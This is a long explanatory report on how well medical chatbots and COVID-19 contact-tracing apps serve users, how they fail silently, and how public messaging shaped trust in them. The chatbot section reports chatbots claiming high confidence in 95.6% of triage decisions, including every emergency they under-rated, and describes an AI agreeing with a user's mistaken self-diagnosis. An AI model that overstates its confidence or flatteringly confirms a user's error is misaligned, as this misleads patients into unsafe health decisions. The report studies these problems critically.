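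In the lung study, respiratory physicians judged 88% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers clinically acceptable, compared with 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74% for Grok 4.1. Xiao and colleagues asked every question twice, in separate conversations. ChatGPT-5.5's two answers were consistent for 94% of questions, and Grok 4.1's for 85%. A user who asks only once cannot tell whether a second attempt would have produced different advice.

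These studies used different cases and scoring from the ChatGPT Health test, so the drop from 52% to between 0% and 22% does not measure how much chatbots improved during 2026. Companies also update their chatbots often, so the rates may already be out of date.

### Whether lay readers notice a bad answer

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could recognise a chatbot's errors. They took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a language model much older than today's, answer them too. Using four physicians' ratings, they classed 56% of GPT-3's answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

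About 100 people then guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right around half of the time, no better than tossing a coin, and were about as confident when they were wrong. Another group of about 100 rated the answers without knowing who had written them:

| Rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
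| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Shekar and colleagues emphasise that people rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, but this is weaker evidence of over-trust than it seems. Readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may have lowered their ratings. Six other physicians, who like the readers did not know the source of each answer, found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the AI's.

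The comparison between high- and low-accuracy AI answers is more worrying. Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers only 0.2 points less on a five-point scale, a much smaller gap than we would expect if they could judge accuracy. Some of those answers may not have been clearly wrong, since an answer went into the low group if three of the four physicians said "maybe". Participants were also imagining themselves as patients when they said they would be fairly willing to follow the advice, and nobody observed what they would do when ill.

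A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help much in judging whether it is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked each chatbot to rate its confidence in every decision. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of decisions, including all 23 emergencies they judged to be less urgent than they were.

### Human-like and machine-like voices

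People may find an answer more convincing if it sounds like a person speaking. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 81 people, most of them under 35. Participants read about a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses, and then heard a recommendation supposedly from an AI. Half of the recommendations agreed with their choice and half contradicted it. The experiment used two voices, one with natural intonation, audible breaths and hesitations, and the other flat and mechanical.

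Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. They rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but once again higher trust ratings came with no significant difference in their decisions, or in their confidence. The estimate of the voice's effect on how often people changed their diagnosis was very imprecise, so the experiment could have missed an effect. Participants also found both voices fairly artificial, so a more lifelike voice might have more influence.

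The experiment shows how easily an AI can change a layperson's mind, whether or not it is right. But the 45.7% is not a rate of over-reliance, because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, and each recommendation came with a short explanation that could have been a good reason to switch.

Agreement from an AI may be the greater danger, because it gives people no reason to reconsider. Participants' confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed with them, and fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see this as confirmation bias. The 0.09 is a little misleading because it combines people who kept their diagnosis and became less sure (down 0.36) with people who switched and became slightly surer of the new one (up 0.24). Some increase after agreement is sensible if the AI is usually right, but it can do harm when a user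 has wrongly decided that chest pain is indigestion and a chatbot agrees.

### Whether a chatbot is better than the alternative

*Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) calls chatbots a serious threat to public health. It relies on the latest version of the NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues, who ran their main tests in May and June 2026. Among general models, advice from GPT-5.5 had the potential to cause severe harm in 8.9% of cases, and advice from the older Llama 4 Maverick in 24.5%. The best systems in the study were specialised clinical tools that look up medical sources, and the lowest rate of potential severe harm was 2.9%.

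These rates do not measure how often chatbots harm the public. The cases were questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, so they were probably harder than most patients' questions and came with much better descriptions. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending an important test. The automated grader often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it.

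Wu and colleagues also scored doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system they tested did better. Chatbots are available at any hour, so they could help people who would otherwise ignore a problem or who can't get an appointment. But patients can't act on all the advice that a doctor could, and many people would have done something about their problem without a chatbot.

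Whether a chatbot reduces harm depends not only on its error rate but also on what its users would have done without it. Suppose the chance of severe harm is 37% for people who do nothing, 9% for those who follow a chatbot, and 5% for those who see a doctor. The chatbot then reduces overall harm if more than one in eight of its users would otherwise have done nothing. If almost all of them would have seen a doctor, it increases harm. This is only an illustration, because the 5% is invented and the other rates come from doctors' cases.

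Chatbots can also help people who do see a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 US adults in the Google Health App. Some used an AI agent designed to prepare them for an appointment, and others used an ordinary chatbot. Those who used the agent more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated the two kinds of conversation as similarly safe. The study had no group without AI, and feeling prepared may not lead to a better appointment.

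It is less clear whether chatbots are better than a web search, which many people would use instead, because none of these studies compared the two among patients. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, physicians wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with web search and medical references alone, but they could judge what they read. Xiao and colleagues point out that a chatbot's direct answer may appear tailored to the user, even when the chatbot has very little information about them. A direct answer is easier to use than a page of search results, but patients may mistake general information for advice about their own case.

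## What contact-tracing apps detected and what they missed

A contact-tracing app usually shows nothing, so its users, unlike chatbot users, have no answer to read and question. They have to work out whether they have not been near anyone infected or the app has missed an encounter. Evaluations during the COVID-19 pandemic found that apps often missed more encounters with infected people than they caught.

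### From exposure to warning

Suppose that Anna sits next to Ben, a stranger, on a train. Ben has COVID-19 but does not know it yet. Anna will get a useful warning only if all of this happens:

1. Both of them have the app running, and their phones exchange random codes by Bluetooth.
2. The app estimates from the strength of the signal that they were close together, and for how long.
3. Ben takes a test, and agrees to report the positive result through the app.
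4. Anna's phone finds Ben's code among those of infected people and calculates a risk score that passes a set threshold.
5. The warning arrives before Anna has infected anyone else.

Bluetooth signal strength is a poor measure of distance because it also depends on the phones, how people carry them and what is around them. BBC News' *NHS Covid-19 app to issue more self-isolate alerts* gives the example of two phones on a train that seem to be 2 metres apart, then 10, then 3, then 8, within 15 minutes, because the signal bounces off the metal fittings. Signals also pass through walls, which stop a virus fairly well.

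The risk score combines several measurements. The NHS COVID-19 app, used in England and Wales, treated 15 minutes at two metres as a high-risk encounter but also considered how infectious the other person probably was that day, according to *The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact of COVID-19 contact tracing mobile applications*. Japan's app, COCOA, multiplied points for the length of the contact, the days since it happened and the signal strength. A low threshold for sending warnings catches more real contacts but also warns more people who were never at risk.

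Many apps, including these two, used a system built by Google and Apple that compares the codes on each user's own phone, so the authorities never learn who met whom. This protects privacy but makes it hard to find out whether the app works. Australia's COVIDSafe and Singapore's TraceTogether instead let infected users share their list of contacts with the health authorities.

### How the losses multiply

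If 20% of people actively use an app and people meet at random, both people will have it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of encounters. Doubling the number of users quadruples this to 16%. People do not meet at random, so the share will be higher than 4% among friends who all install the app and lower in groups where hardly anyone has it.

These figures understate the app's coverage for someone who already has it, because detecting an encounter then depends only on whether the other person has it too. With 20% uptake, the app could detect 20% of that user's encounters but could not warn them about the other 80%.

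The later steps reduce the figure further. Geenen, Raymenants and colleagues (2023), in *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium*, measured most of the chain among university students in Leuven, by asking infected students and the contacts they named what had happened on their phones:

| Step | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The infected student used the app | 46% |
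| The student reported the positive result through it | 49% |
| The contact used the app | 45% |
| The contact received a warning | 43% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 4.3%, so the app warned roughly one exposed contact in 23. No single step explains the low rate. Even if every phone had detected every contact, only about 10% of exposed contacts would have received a warning. For a student who already used the app, the chance of a warning was 0.46 × 0.49 × 0.43, also about 10%.

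The 43% comes from only 40 contacts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 59%. But a separate count supports the overall result. Of all the students who came for a test because a contact tracer identified them, 5.5% had also received a warning from the app.

The app's warnings arrived on average 1.2 days after the infected student's test result, compared with 2.3 days for a message from the contact tracers. The study may have affected the delay, since asking students about the app could have reminded them to report their result.

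### Four apps, five detection rates

Reported detection rates for contact-tracing apps run from 4% to 80%, mostly because researchers counted different parts of the chain.

| App and place | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smittestopp, Norway | Encounters detected when both phones run the app | About 80% |
| Coronalert, Leuven | Contacts warned when both people use the app and the infected one reports | 43% |
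| COVIDSafe, New South Wales | Known close contacts detected, among those expected to have the app | 15% |
| TraceTogether, a Singapore hospital | Doctor–patient contacts detected, whether or not the patient had the app | 6.5% |
| Coronalert, Leuven | All known contacts of infected students who were warned | 4.3% |

The Norwegian figure is the most favourable. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* (Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from about 545,000 phones. An iPhone detected another iPhone 54% of the time, and an Android phone detected another Android phone 74% of the time. Because the app sent its data to a central server, only one of the two phones had to detect the other. For two iPhones, the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.46² = 79%.

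This calculation assumes that the two phones succeed or fail independently. If a phone is at the bottom of a bag, both may miss the encounter for the same reason, and the true rate would be lower. The researchers also had no data on infections. They estimated that at least 11% of the close contacts were between people who didn't know each other. A contact tracer could hardly have found these people by asking, which is the best argument for having an app.

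The Singapore study is close to a worst case. *Performance of Digital Contact Tracing Tools for COVID-19 Response in Singapore* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) covers 18 doctors at a COVID-19 screening centre over ten days. Everybody wore an electronic tag, and the doctors urged patients to install TraceTogether. The tags and the app together detected 826 contacts, and the app detected 54 of them. One day's medical records showed that the participating doctors had treated 32 patients, none of whom the app had detected.

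Few patients seem to have activated the app, so the 6.5% rate is weak evidence of how well Bluetooth worked. The type of phone also mattered. The rate was 9.7% for doctors with Android phones and 2.7% for those with iPhones. The developers later improved the iPhone version.

### COVIDSafe in New South Wales

The Australian evaluation is especially useful because it followed a national app in ordinary use. In *Effectiveness evaluation of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales*, Vogt, Haire and colleagues examined all 619 people over 12 who caught COVID-19 locally between May and November 2020. Contact tracers found more than 25,300 close contacts of these people by conventional means.

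Only 137 of the 619 (22%) used the app. It suggested 205 contacts, and the tracers judged 79 of them to be real close contacts, a positive predictive value of 39%. The tracers already knew about 62 of the 79, so over six months the app added 17 people, none of whom turned out to be infected.

*The COVIDSafe app was designed to help contact tracers* (Vogt et al., 2022) describes false contacts such as neighbours in different flats, customers in adjoining restaurants and people waiting in separate cars for a COVID-19 test. Tracers had to spend time checking each one.

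The 15% sensitivity is based on 35 detected contacts out of an estimated 236 who had the app. Nobody knew which contacts had it, so the researchers assumed that contacts used it as often as infected people did. The estimate seems to include only contacts of infected people who used the app themselves, because applying the 22% usage rate to all 25,300 contacts would give more than 5,000. If so, the 15% leaves out most of the contacts missed because of low uptake.

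One reason for the low figure was that COVIDSafe worked badly on iPhones. Until 19 June 2020, it needed the phone unlocked and the app open on the screen, according to *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*. In that survey, 45% of iPhone users said they used it this way. For the others, the app could miss people nearby without alerting the user.

It was hard for an app to prove useful in New South Wales, because infections were few and tracers were finding about 40 contacts per case without it. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness of digital contact tracing* (Bannister-Tyrrell, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that 17 countries and areas in the Western Pacific had introduced such tools, but only the Singapore and New South Wales studies had tested effectiveness. An app might add more where infections are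 rising faster than tracers can make calls. In Leuven, though, the app's share of the work did not grow when cases surged, perhaps because the university could quickly hire more students as tracers.

### Infections averted by the NHS app

England and Wales had far more infections, and studies of the NHS app reached a much more positive conclusion. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated the app's effect from late September to the end of December 2020, when about 28% of the population used it regularly. One method gave an estimate of 284,000 cases averted (range 108,000 to 450,000), and a second gave 594,000 (317,000 to 914,000). About 1.9 million cases actually occurred.

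The first method starts with the warnings the app sent, about 1.7 million in total. An estimated 6% of the people who received one went on to report a positive test, which makes roughly 102,000 infected people. The researchers then estimated how many infections each of them could still have caused, how strictly they would stay away from others, and how many further infections would have followed. They calculated that the app averted almost three cases per infected person warned. This is possible because preventing an infection early in a wave also prevents the later infections it would have led to.

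The least certain part of the evidence is how people behaved after a warning. In one British survey, only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while other surveys found more than 80%. The main estimate of cases averted is based on the assumption that quarantine prevented 61% of the transmission that was still preventable. If the true figure was half that, the app averted half as many cases.

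The second method, which does not need this assumption, compares neighbouring local authorities that had similar case rates before the app existed. Each extra percentage point in app use was associated with about 2.3% fewer cases. But people who install an app may also be more careful in other ways, and matching neighbours removes only part of that difference. Michelle Kendall, who worked on the study, writes in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (2021) that places with more users certainly had fewer cases, but that the researchers found it hard to tell how much of the difference the app caused.

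*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) used the first method to estimate that the app averted about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000) in its first year. The estimates assume that a warning led people to cut their risky contacts by 60% before the Delta variant arrived and by 40% afterwards. Many of the researchers behind these studies had advised the government on the app or helped to build it. An independent analysis of the same data would be welcome, though the researchers' involvement isn't a reason to dismiss their results.

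The British and Belgian results are more compatible than they look. The British studies estimated how many infections the app prevented in total, while the Leuven study compared the app with contact tracers, who found ten times as many infected people. Geenen and colleagues point out that, given how many people used the NHS app and reported their results, it probably reached about as small a share of contacts as the Belgian app. In a large epidemic, an app that reaches only a few percent of contacts can still warn 100,000 infected people.

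Most users learned much less from the NHS app. About 560,000 users tested positive in those three months. If the app warned 102,000 of them beforehand, about 82% received no warning.

### What it means to get no alert

Suppose 10,000 app users each have a 2% chance of having been close to an infected person in the past week, and the app detects 15% of such exposures and gives no false alerts.

| | Exposed | Not exposed | Total |
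|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| No alert | 170 | 9,800 | 9,970 |

Of the 9,970 users without an alert, 170 were exposed, or 1.7%. Not getting an alert therefore lowers the estimated chance that a user was exposed from 2% to 1.7%. False alerts hardly change this estimate. If only 39% of alerts were correct, as in New South Wales, there would be 47 false alerts, and the estimate would still be 1.7%.

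The general formula, ignoring false alerts, is

chance of exposure after no alert = e(1 − s) ÷ (1 − es)

where e is the chance of exposure beforehand and s is the share of exposures that the app detects. The result depends heavily on s:

| Share of exposures detected | Chance of exposure after no alert |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 15% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 0.4% |

The 15% probably applies only when the infected person also had COVIDSafe, and only 22% of infected people did. For exposure to any infected person, the share falls to about 0.22 × 0.15 = 3%, as in the first row. Even that is uncertain, because the researchers could test the app only on contacts that tracers had found, and it might do better or worse at detecting contact between strangers, such as on a bus.

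The calculation also uses the same chance of exposure for every user. Someone who spent an evening in a crowded bar might start with a 10% chance, and getting no alert would lower that only to 8.6%. People's knowledge of their own week is usually a much better guide to their risk than the app is.

An alert is more informative. Kendall and colleagues found that the odds of testing positive were always at least 2.4 times as high for recently alerted users of the NHS app as for other users, and usually more than three times as high. But most people who received an alert were not infected. In Leuven, 5.0% of students who got tested only because of an alert had the virus, compared with 9.8% of non-users whom tracers had contacted.

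In the Leuven study, 13.8% of students with symptoms who did not use the app were infected, compared with 10.8% of app users with symptoms who had received no alert. Geenen and colleagues take this as a sign that the absence of an alert carried some information. However, students who used the app may also have been more careful, or quicker to get tested for an ordinary cold. A better comparison is with all app users who had symptoms. The study's figures imply that about 11.2% of them were infected, so the rate among those who had received no alert was less than half a percentage point lower.

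These calculations assume that the app is working. Two national apps failed for weeks or months without their users being able to tell.

### Japan's COCOA

Japan released its contact-tracing app, COCOA, in June 2020. By September it was sending too many notifications, and local health centres were struggling with the extra work. On 28 September the developers released an update to fix this. From then on, the app gave no warnings on Android phones, even to users who had spent 15 minutes within a metre of someone who later reported a positive test.

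Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare explains that the fault arose because Google's system returned values that the COCOA app was not designed to handle. When the app multiplied its points together on an Android phone, the product was always below the threshold. The app kept recording nearby phones but never reported a contact.

An official investigation found several missed opportunities to discover the fault. According to the ministry's summary, the developers released the update without testing the whole sequence from contact to warning, because they had no suitable test environment. The investigators thought this understandable up to a point, given the hurry, but noted that other tests might have revealed that no warnings were arriving. A test environment was ready on 12 October, but nobody made it a priority to run the missing test.

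On 25 November someone described the problem on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. It was added to a list of points to review on 4 December, but the ministry's full investigation report (2021) records that no one considered what to do about it. In January, news organisations began to report that users had not received warnings they should have. The contractor then tested the app on real phones and told the ministry about the fault on 1 February 2021. Two days later the ministry announced it, and the health minister admitted that the app had in effect not been working, as Jiji Press (2021) reported. A corrected version was released on 18 February.

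The ministry's explanation of the fault covers Android phones in general. *Japan's COVID-19 Contact Notification App Malfunctions for Over 4 Months* (Kwon) reports that about 7.7 million of the app's 24.6 million downloads were on Android phones. Some early reports made the failure sound smaller. *Japan's COVID-19 app failed to pass on some contact warnings* (Swift, 2021) cites the broadcaster NHK as saying the fault affected about 30% of Android users, but that figure is probably the Android share of all downloads.

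Users had little chance of noticing the failure because warnings were rare even when the app worked. Swift reports that COCOA had recorded about 10,000 positive cases when Japan had had 390,000. An Android user who received no warnings for four months would have had much the same experience as most iPhone users. To suspect a fault, the Android user would have had to know that someone near them had tested positive and reported it in the app.

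When the ministry (2021) announced the fault, it asked Android users to keep the app because their phones were still recording contacts, so the corrected version would be able to warn them about encounters in the previous 14 days. The corrected version could not help anyone exposed in October. The app stopped sending notifications in November 2022, after Japan had limited which patients could register a positive result. In its final report on COCOA, the Digital Agency (2023) acknowledged that the public had lost trust in the app because of the Android failure.

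### The NHS app's risk threshold

The NHS app failed only partly, which made the problem even harder to see. When it launched nationally on 24 September 2020, the developers added the other person's likely infectiousness to the risk score. This changed the scale of the scores, so they planned to lower the threshold from 900 to 180, but did not do so. Sidhu and Appleton (2020), who were in charge of the app, disclosed this in a government blog post on 29 October, when a new version lowered the threshold to 120.

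For five weeks, an encounter needed five times the intended score to trigger a warning. MedCity News reports that three minutes near a highly infectious person should have been enough. If the score rises in proportion to time, that encounter would have needed to last 15 minutes.

BBC News gives a somewhat different explanation, that the app required a higher score because the health secretary was worried about false alerts. Both explanations could be true if that worry made people slower to question a low number of warnings. But Sidhu and Appleton say the threshold was due to come down at launch.

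After the update, the app sent 2.9 times as many warnings per infected user, so the earlier version had missed about two thirds of the warnings the updated one would have sent. The update used a new threshold of 120 and a better method of estimating distance, so the share missing was probably smaller when measured against the original plan.

The correction also works as a rough experiment, because an app that prevented infections should have prevented more once it sent more warnings. In the main comparison of neighbouring areas by Wymant and colleagues, the reduction in cases for each extra percentage point of users rose from 1.1% before the correction to 2.7% after it. This is weak evidence that the app worked, because the margins of error overlap and a national lockdown began at about the same time. In another of their analyses, which compared matched pairs of areas, the estimated effect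 was larger before the correction (5.1%) than after it (3.9%).

Several things helped to hide the fault. The app's privacy protections prevented officials from seeing whom it had told to stay at home, so they could not check whether particular contacts had received a warning. They had some figures on the total number of alerts but had not published them. ITPro's *NHS COVID-19 app failed to ask users to self-isolate* reports that they refused to say how many people had been told to isolate, so outsiders could not notice that the number was low. Even officials would have found the number hard to judge, since nobody knew how many alerts a new app should send.

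Many users also received messages about a "possible exposure", which were a misleading sign of activity. Google and Apple's system sent them whenever the app checked an encounter, even if the app then scored it as low-risk. The app's developers treated these messages as a nuisance, and from 13 October they sent a second message telling users to ignore the first. Some of the encounters must have scored between 180 and 900, so some users were told that they did not need to do anything when they should have been told to stay at home.

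## How public messages shaped beliefs about health apps

People usually hear about an app before they use it, so their initial trust depends on what officials, advertisements and the app's name have led them to expect. With most software, experience soon corrects a mistaken first impression. Drivers, for example, trust a navigation app less after it sends them down a closed road. Users of contact-tracing apps rarely get this correction, because they usually can't tell when the app has missed an exposure.

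A message can change how often users think the app fails, which is p in the checking rule, and what they conclude when it sends no alert. Suppose again that a user has a 2% chance of having been near an infected person in the past week. If the app detects 3% of exposures, a week without an alert lowers that chance to 1.9%. A user who reasons correctly but wrongly believes that the app detects 90% of exposures would put it at 0.2%, almost ten times too low. For someone who spent an evening in a crowded bar and starts with a 10% chance, the two figures are 9.7% and 1.1%.

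Descriptions do not always have this effect. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, hearing that an adviser had been extensively tested influenced the cadets but made almost no difference to the public.

### Protecting the user, protecting others and helping tracers

Officials often treated three claims as one: that the app protects the person who installs it, that it protects other people, and that it helps contact tracers. Anna's train journey with Ben shows why these claims differ. A warning reaches Anna after the journey, so it can't stop Ben from infecting her. It may get her tested and treated sooner, but the main benefit goes to the people she would have met over the next few days, provided she stays at home.

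The app can also protect Anna before she boards the train, because Ben might have stayed at home if he had received a warning a few days earlier. This only works if Ben has the app, but Anna doesn't need it herself.

| Claim | How it could be true | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The app protects its user | The user gets tested earlier, and fewer infected people are out and about | Mostly on other people using the app |
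| The app protects others | Users who receive a warning stay away from people | Warnings arriving in time, and users acting on them |
| The app helps contact tracers | Tracers learn of contacts they would have missed | Tracers having access to the contacts, and the app finding new ones |

The third claim fitted COVIDSafe much better than it fitted apps that used Google and Apple's system. COVIDSafe's main purpose was to give contact tracers a list of contacts, which the other apps did not provide.

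### What officials promised

Three days after COVIDSafe launched in April 2020, Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, compared the app to sunscreen. The Otago Daily Times' *Treat tracing app like sunscreen* quotes him telling reporters that people who go out in the sun "have to put sunscreen on" and that "This is the same thing". He also called the app Australia's "ticket" to doing the things people loved again. *Navigating the COVIDSafe app rhetoric* (Floreani, 2020), an essay on the website of the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, quotes a longer version of his remarks, including "It protects you, it protects your family, it protects your loved ones".

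Sunscreen is a poor comparison for a contact-tracing app. The app works after an exposure, mainly protects other people, and does nothing unless they have it too, whereas sunscreen protects the person wearing it before any harm is done, whether or not anyone else uses it. Morrison may only have meant that using the app should become a habit, and he also said that it protected Australians "as a nation", which was more accurate. But someone who took the comparison literally would have expected the app to keep them from getting infected.

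Ayres, Romano and Sotis (2020), in *How to Make COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps work*, describe how several other governments promoted their apps. Costa and Milne (2022), in *Understanding ‘passivity’ in digital health through imaginaries and experiences*, looked at the British and Italian campaigns. The messages varied in whom they promised to protect:

| App | Message | Who or what would benefit |
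|---|---|---|
| Corona-Warn-App, Germany | Chancellor Angela Merkel called it a companion and protector, and a helper for the community | The user and others |
| StopCovid, France | The health minister tweeted that holidaymakers could use it to protect themselves and the people they met | The user and others |
| Immuni, Italy | "Protect yourself, your family and your country" (in translation) | The user and others |
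| NHS COVID-19, England and Wales | "the app that helps protect them from Coronavirus", about the people users love | Others |
| COVIDWISE, Virginia | The governor said it could "help us catch new cases early" | Efforts to find cases |

The British slogan was fairly accurate, because users who isolate after a warning may avoid infecting their families. The governor of Virginia promised the least. People who heard Merkel's "protector" could not tell whether it referred to the user, the community or both.

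Floreani argues that Morrison's message created "a false sense of security" and a dangerous illusion that the app prevented infection. The worry is reasonable, but Floreani gives no evidence of what Australians concluded from the message.

### Safety statuses on the screen

In April 2020, a campaign for the Indian government's app, Aarogya Setu, presented it as a personal bodyguard, in an advertisement featuring the film star Ajay Devgn. The app gave each user a colour-coded status, with green for low risk. At the end of that month, the government told its employees to check the app before leaving for work and to travel only if it showed "safe" or "low risk".

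Aarogya Setu could not notice danger and step in before it did harm, as a bodyguard is supposed to. The order to employees also made the green status a condition for going to work. An employee who felt well and saw green had little reason to think about the crowded room they had sat in two days earlier. The order may have kept some infected people at home, though, who would otherwise have gone to work.

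Other apps used more careful wording. *Early Perceptions of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps in German-Speaking Countries* (Zimmermann, Fiske and colleagues, 2021) compared three of them. The Swiss and Austrian apps had two levels, "no warnings" and "potential infection". The German app also had "unknown risk", for when it had not been running long enough to assess the risk.

"No warnings" means only that the app has received none, which can be true even if it has missed every exposure. The user is "safe" only if the app detects nearly all exposures or the user was unlikely to have had one. "Unknown risk" is useful because it tells people that the app cannot yet judge their risk, but it covered only one reason the app might not know. Someone who had run the app for a month could still have met many infected people who did not have the app.

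### Why downloads became the goal

Officials had good reason to want as many users as possible, because doubling the number of users quadruples the share of encounters an app can cover. Early models suggested that an app could stop the pandemic if 60% of people downloaded it, according to Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies*. An app with fewer users could still prevent some cases in those models, but 60% gave governments an ambitious target.

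Ayres and colleagues conclude that most official communication aimed to increase downloads by emphasising how the apps could contain the virus and reassuring people about privacy. When COVIDSafe had 2.8 million downloads, Morrison asked for "millions and millions and millions more". *The Efficacy, Equity and Externalities of Australia’s COVIDSafe App* (Selby, 2021) quotes him urging Australians to "Slip, slop and slap on the app!", a play on a well-known sunscreen slogan, and telling them that more downloads were important for reopening the economy. The government may have spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising.

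Downloads were also easy to count, so a minister could announce the number every morning. Nobody knew at launch what share of exposures an app would detect, and researchers took months to find out.

But people who downloaded an app did not always use it. Walrave, Waeterloos and Ponnet (2022), in *Reasons for Nonuse, Discontinuation of Use, and Acceptance of Additional Functionalities*, surveyed 1,850 Dutch-speaking Belgians about a month after the launch of Coronalert, the app the Leuven researchers studied. Of the 857 who had downloaded it, 144 had never activated it and 64 had deleted it, so about 24% were not using it. Walrave and colleagues also cite figures showing that only 37% of users who tested positive reported the result through the app. Floreani points out that even in Iceland, where almost 40% of people downloaded a working app, it turned out to be of minimal use.

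The main public controversy was about privacy, which may have drawn attention away from accuracy. Costa and Milne note that the British and Italian apps explained privacy early in set-up, and that other questions received far less scrutiny. Someone could therefore learn a lot about where the app stored its codes without learning how many exposures it might miss.

### What people believed about the apps

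Walrave and colleagues showed participants a short explanation of how Coronalert worked, then asked whether they agreed with several statements about it. The answers may therefore be better informed than those of the general public.

| Statement | Users who agreed | Non-users who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Using it helps the government fight the virus | 82% | 36% |
| It is quicker than contact tracing by phone | 74% | 40% |
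| Using it helps to reduce the spread of the virus | 69% | 33% |
| Users know rapidly when they have been in contact with an infected person | 63% | 58% |
| Using it helps to prevent loved ones from being infected | 52% | 47% |

Users and non-users differed most on whether the app helped the country. They differed very little on whether it would protect their loved ones or alert users to contact with an infected person. This suggests that belief in the app's benefit to society mattered more than these other beliefs in deciding whether to install it, though people may also have come to think better of the app after installing it.

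Responses to the fourth statement suggest some over-trust. In Leuven, a student who used the app had only about a 10% chance of receiving a warning after exposure to an infected student. Yet 63% of users, and nearly as many non-users, agreed that users "know rapidly" about such contacts. The statement, however, combined how quickly a warning arrived with how likely it was to arrive. People who agreed may have meant only that when warnings came, they came quickly, which was true.

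Germans were more sceptical. Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed 4,357 people in four rounds, two before the launch of the Corona-Warn-App and two after. People were pessimistic about whether the app would reduce the spread of the virus or help them return to normal activities. They were more pessimistic than earlier respondents had been about hypothetical apps. Users were more hopeful than non-users, but even they generally did not have high confidence that the app was effective.

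The main reason people gave for downloading the app was to protect their own health and that of others. Their wish for protection is not evidence that they thought the app protected them well, since it makes sense to install a free app that has only a small chance of helping.

People misunderstood contact-tracing apps early on. Zimmermann and colleagues interviewed people in spring 2020, when Austria already had an app but Germany and Switzerland did not. Of the 110 people who discussed the apps, several were unsure what the apps did, and some confused them with programs that track the movements of crowds. Walrave and colleagues cite an Australian study that also found important misconceptions about what the technology could do.

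A particularly risky misconception would be that the app gives live warnings, like a smoke alarm, when an infected person comes near. No contact-tracing app could warn people about someone like Ben, who had not yet taken a test. A person who expected live warnings might take a silent phone on a crowded bus as a sign that nobody nearby was infected.

Expectations varied among the 30 people aged 50 to 88 whom Costa and Milne interviewed in Britain and Italy. One British woman hoped the app would give her some control and make it easier to leave lockdown without "Corona-phobia". Another planned to use it on a trip to IKEA but understood that it would not protect her there, only "give me information afterwards". An Italian woman whose daughter had put the app on her phone complained that "it never rings". She may have expected an alarm, or may just have found the app useless. Another Italian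 opened the app now and then to make sure it had not been deactivated, which was sensible but could not show whether the app would detect a contact.

Some people in the study distrusted the apps for the opposite reason. The woman whose phone never rang had earlier feared that the app would react to every brief encounter and that she would "have to stay at home all the time". Several of the Italians thought everyday care mattered more than having the app, and that relying on it could expose them to the risk it was meant to reduce.

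Businesses could misunderstand the app too. The Otago Daily Times reports that a chamber of commerce in northern Sydney had to withdraw its advice that traders should ban customers without COVIDSafe. Having the app doesn't show whether a customer is infected, though it could make them easier to trace later.

Schrills, in *Effects of User Experience in Automated Information Processing on Perceived Usefulness*, surveyed 317 users of the Corona-Warn-App more than a year after its launch. How trustworthy they found the app was the strongest direct predictor of whether they intended to use it, ahead of a sense of moral obligation. Anyone who wants more people to use an app therefore has a reason to build trust in it, even if the app doesn't deserve that trust. The users mostly asked for more detail about their contacts, such as the place and time, which would have helped them judge whether an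 alert was plausible.

### Praise, drawbacks and worry

Surveys like these can't show whether official messages caused people's beliefs. Ayres and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,500 US residents. They showed one group the advantages of contact-tracing apps, in the style of government campaigns. A second group saw both the advantages and the drawbacks, and a third saw neither.

Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were in the coming week to:

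- attend small gatherings
- attend large gatherings
- see older relatives or other people at risk
- stay at home except for essential shopping
- wear a mask.

They also rated how worried they were about catching COVID-19 and how likely they were to download an app.

| Outcome | Advantages only | Advantages and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about COVID-19, compared with no information | Lower (significant at the 1% level) | Slightly lower (significant only at the 10% level) |
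| Intended behaviour | No significant change | No significant change |
| Willingness to download | Higher | Higher, and more consistently so |

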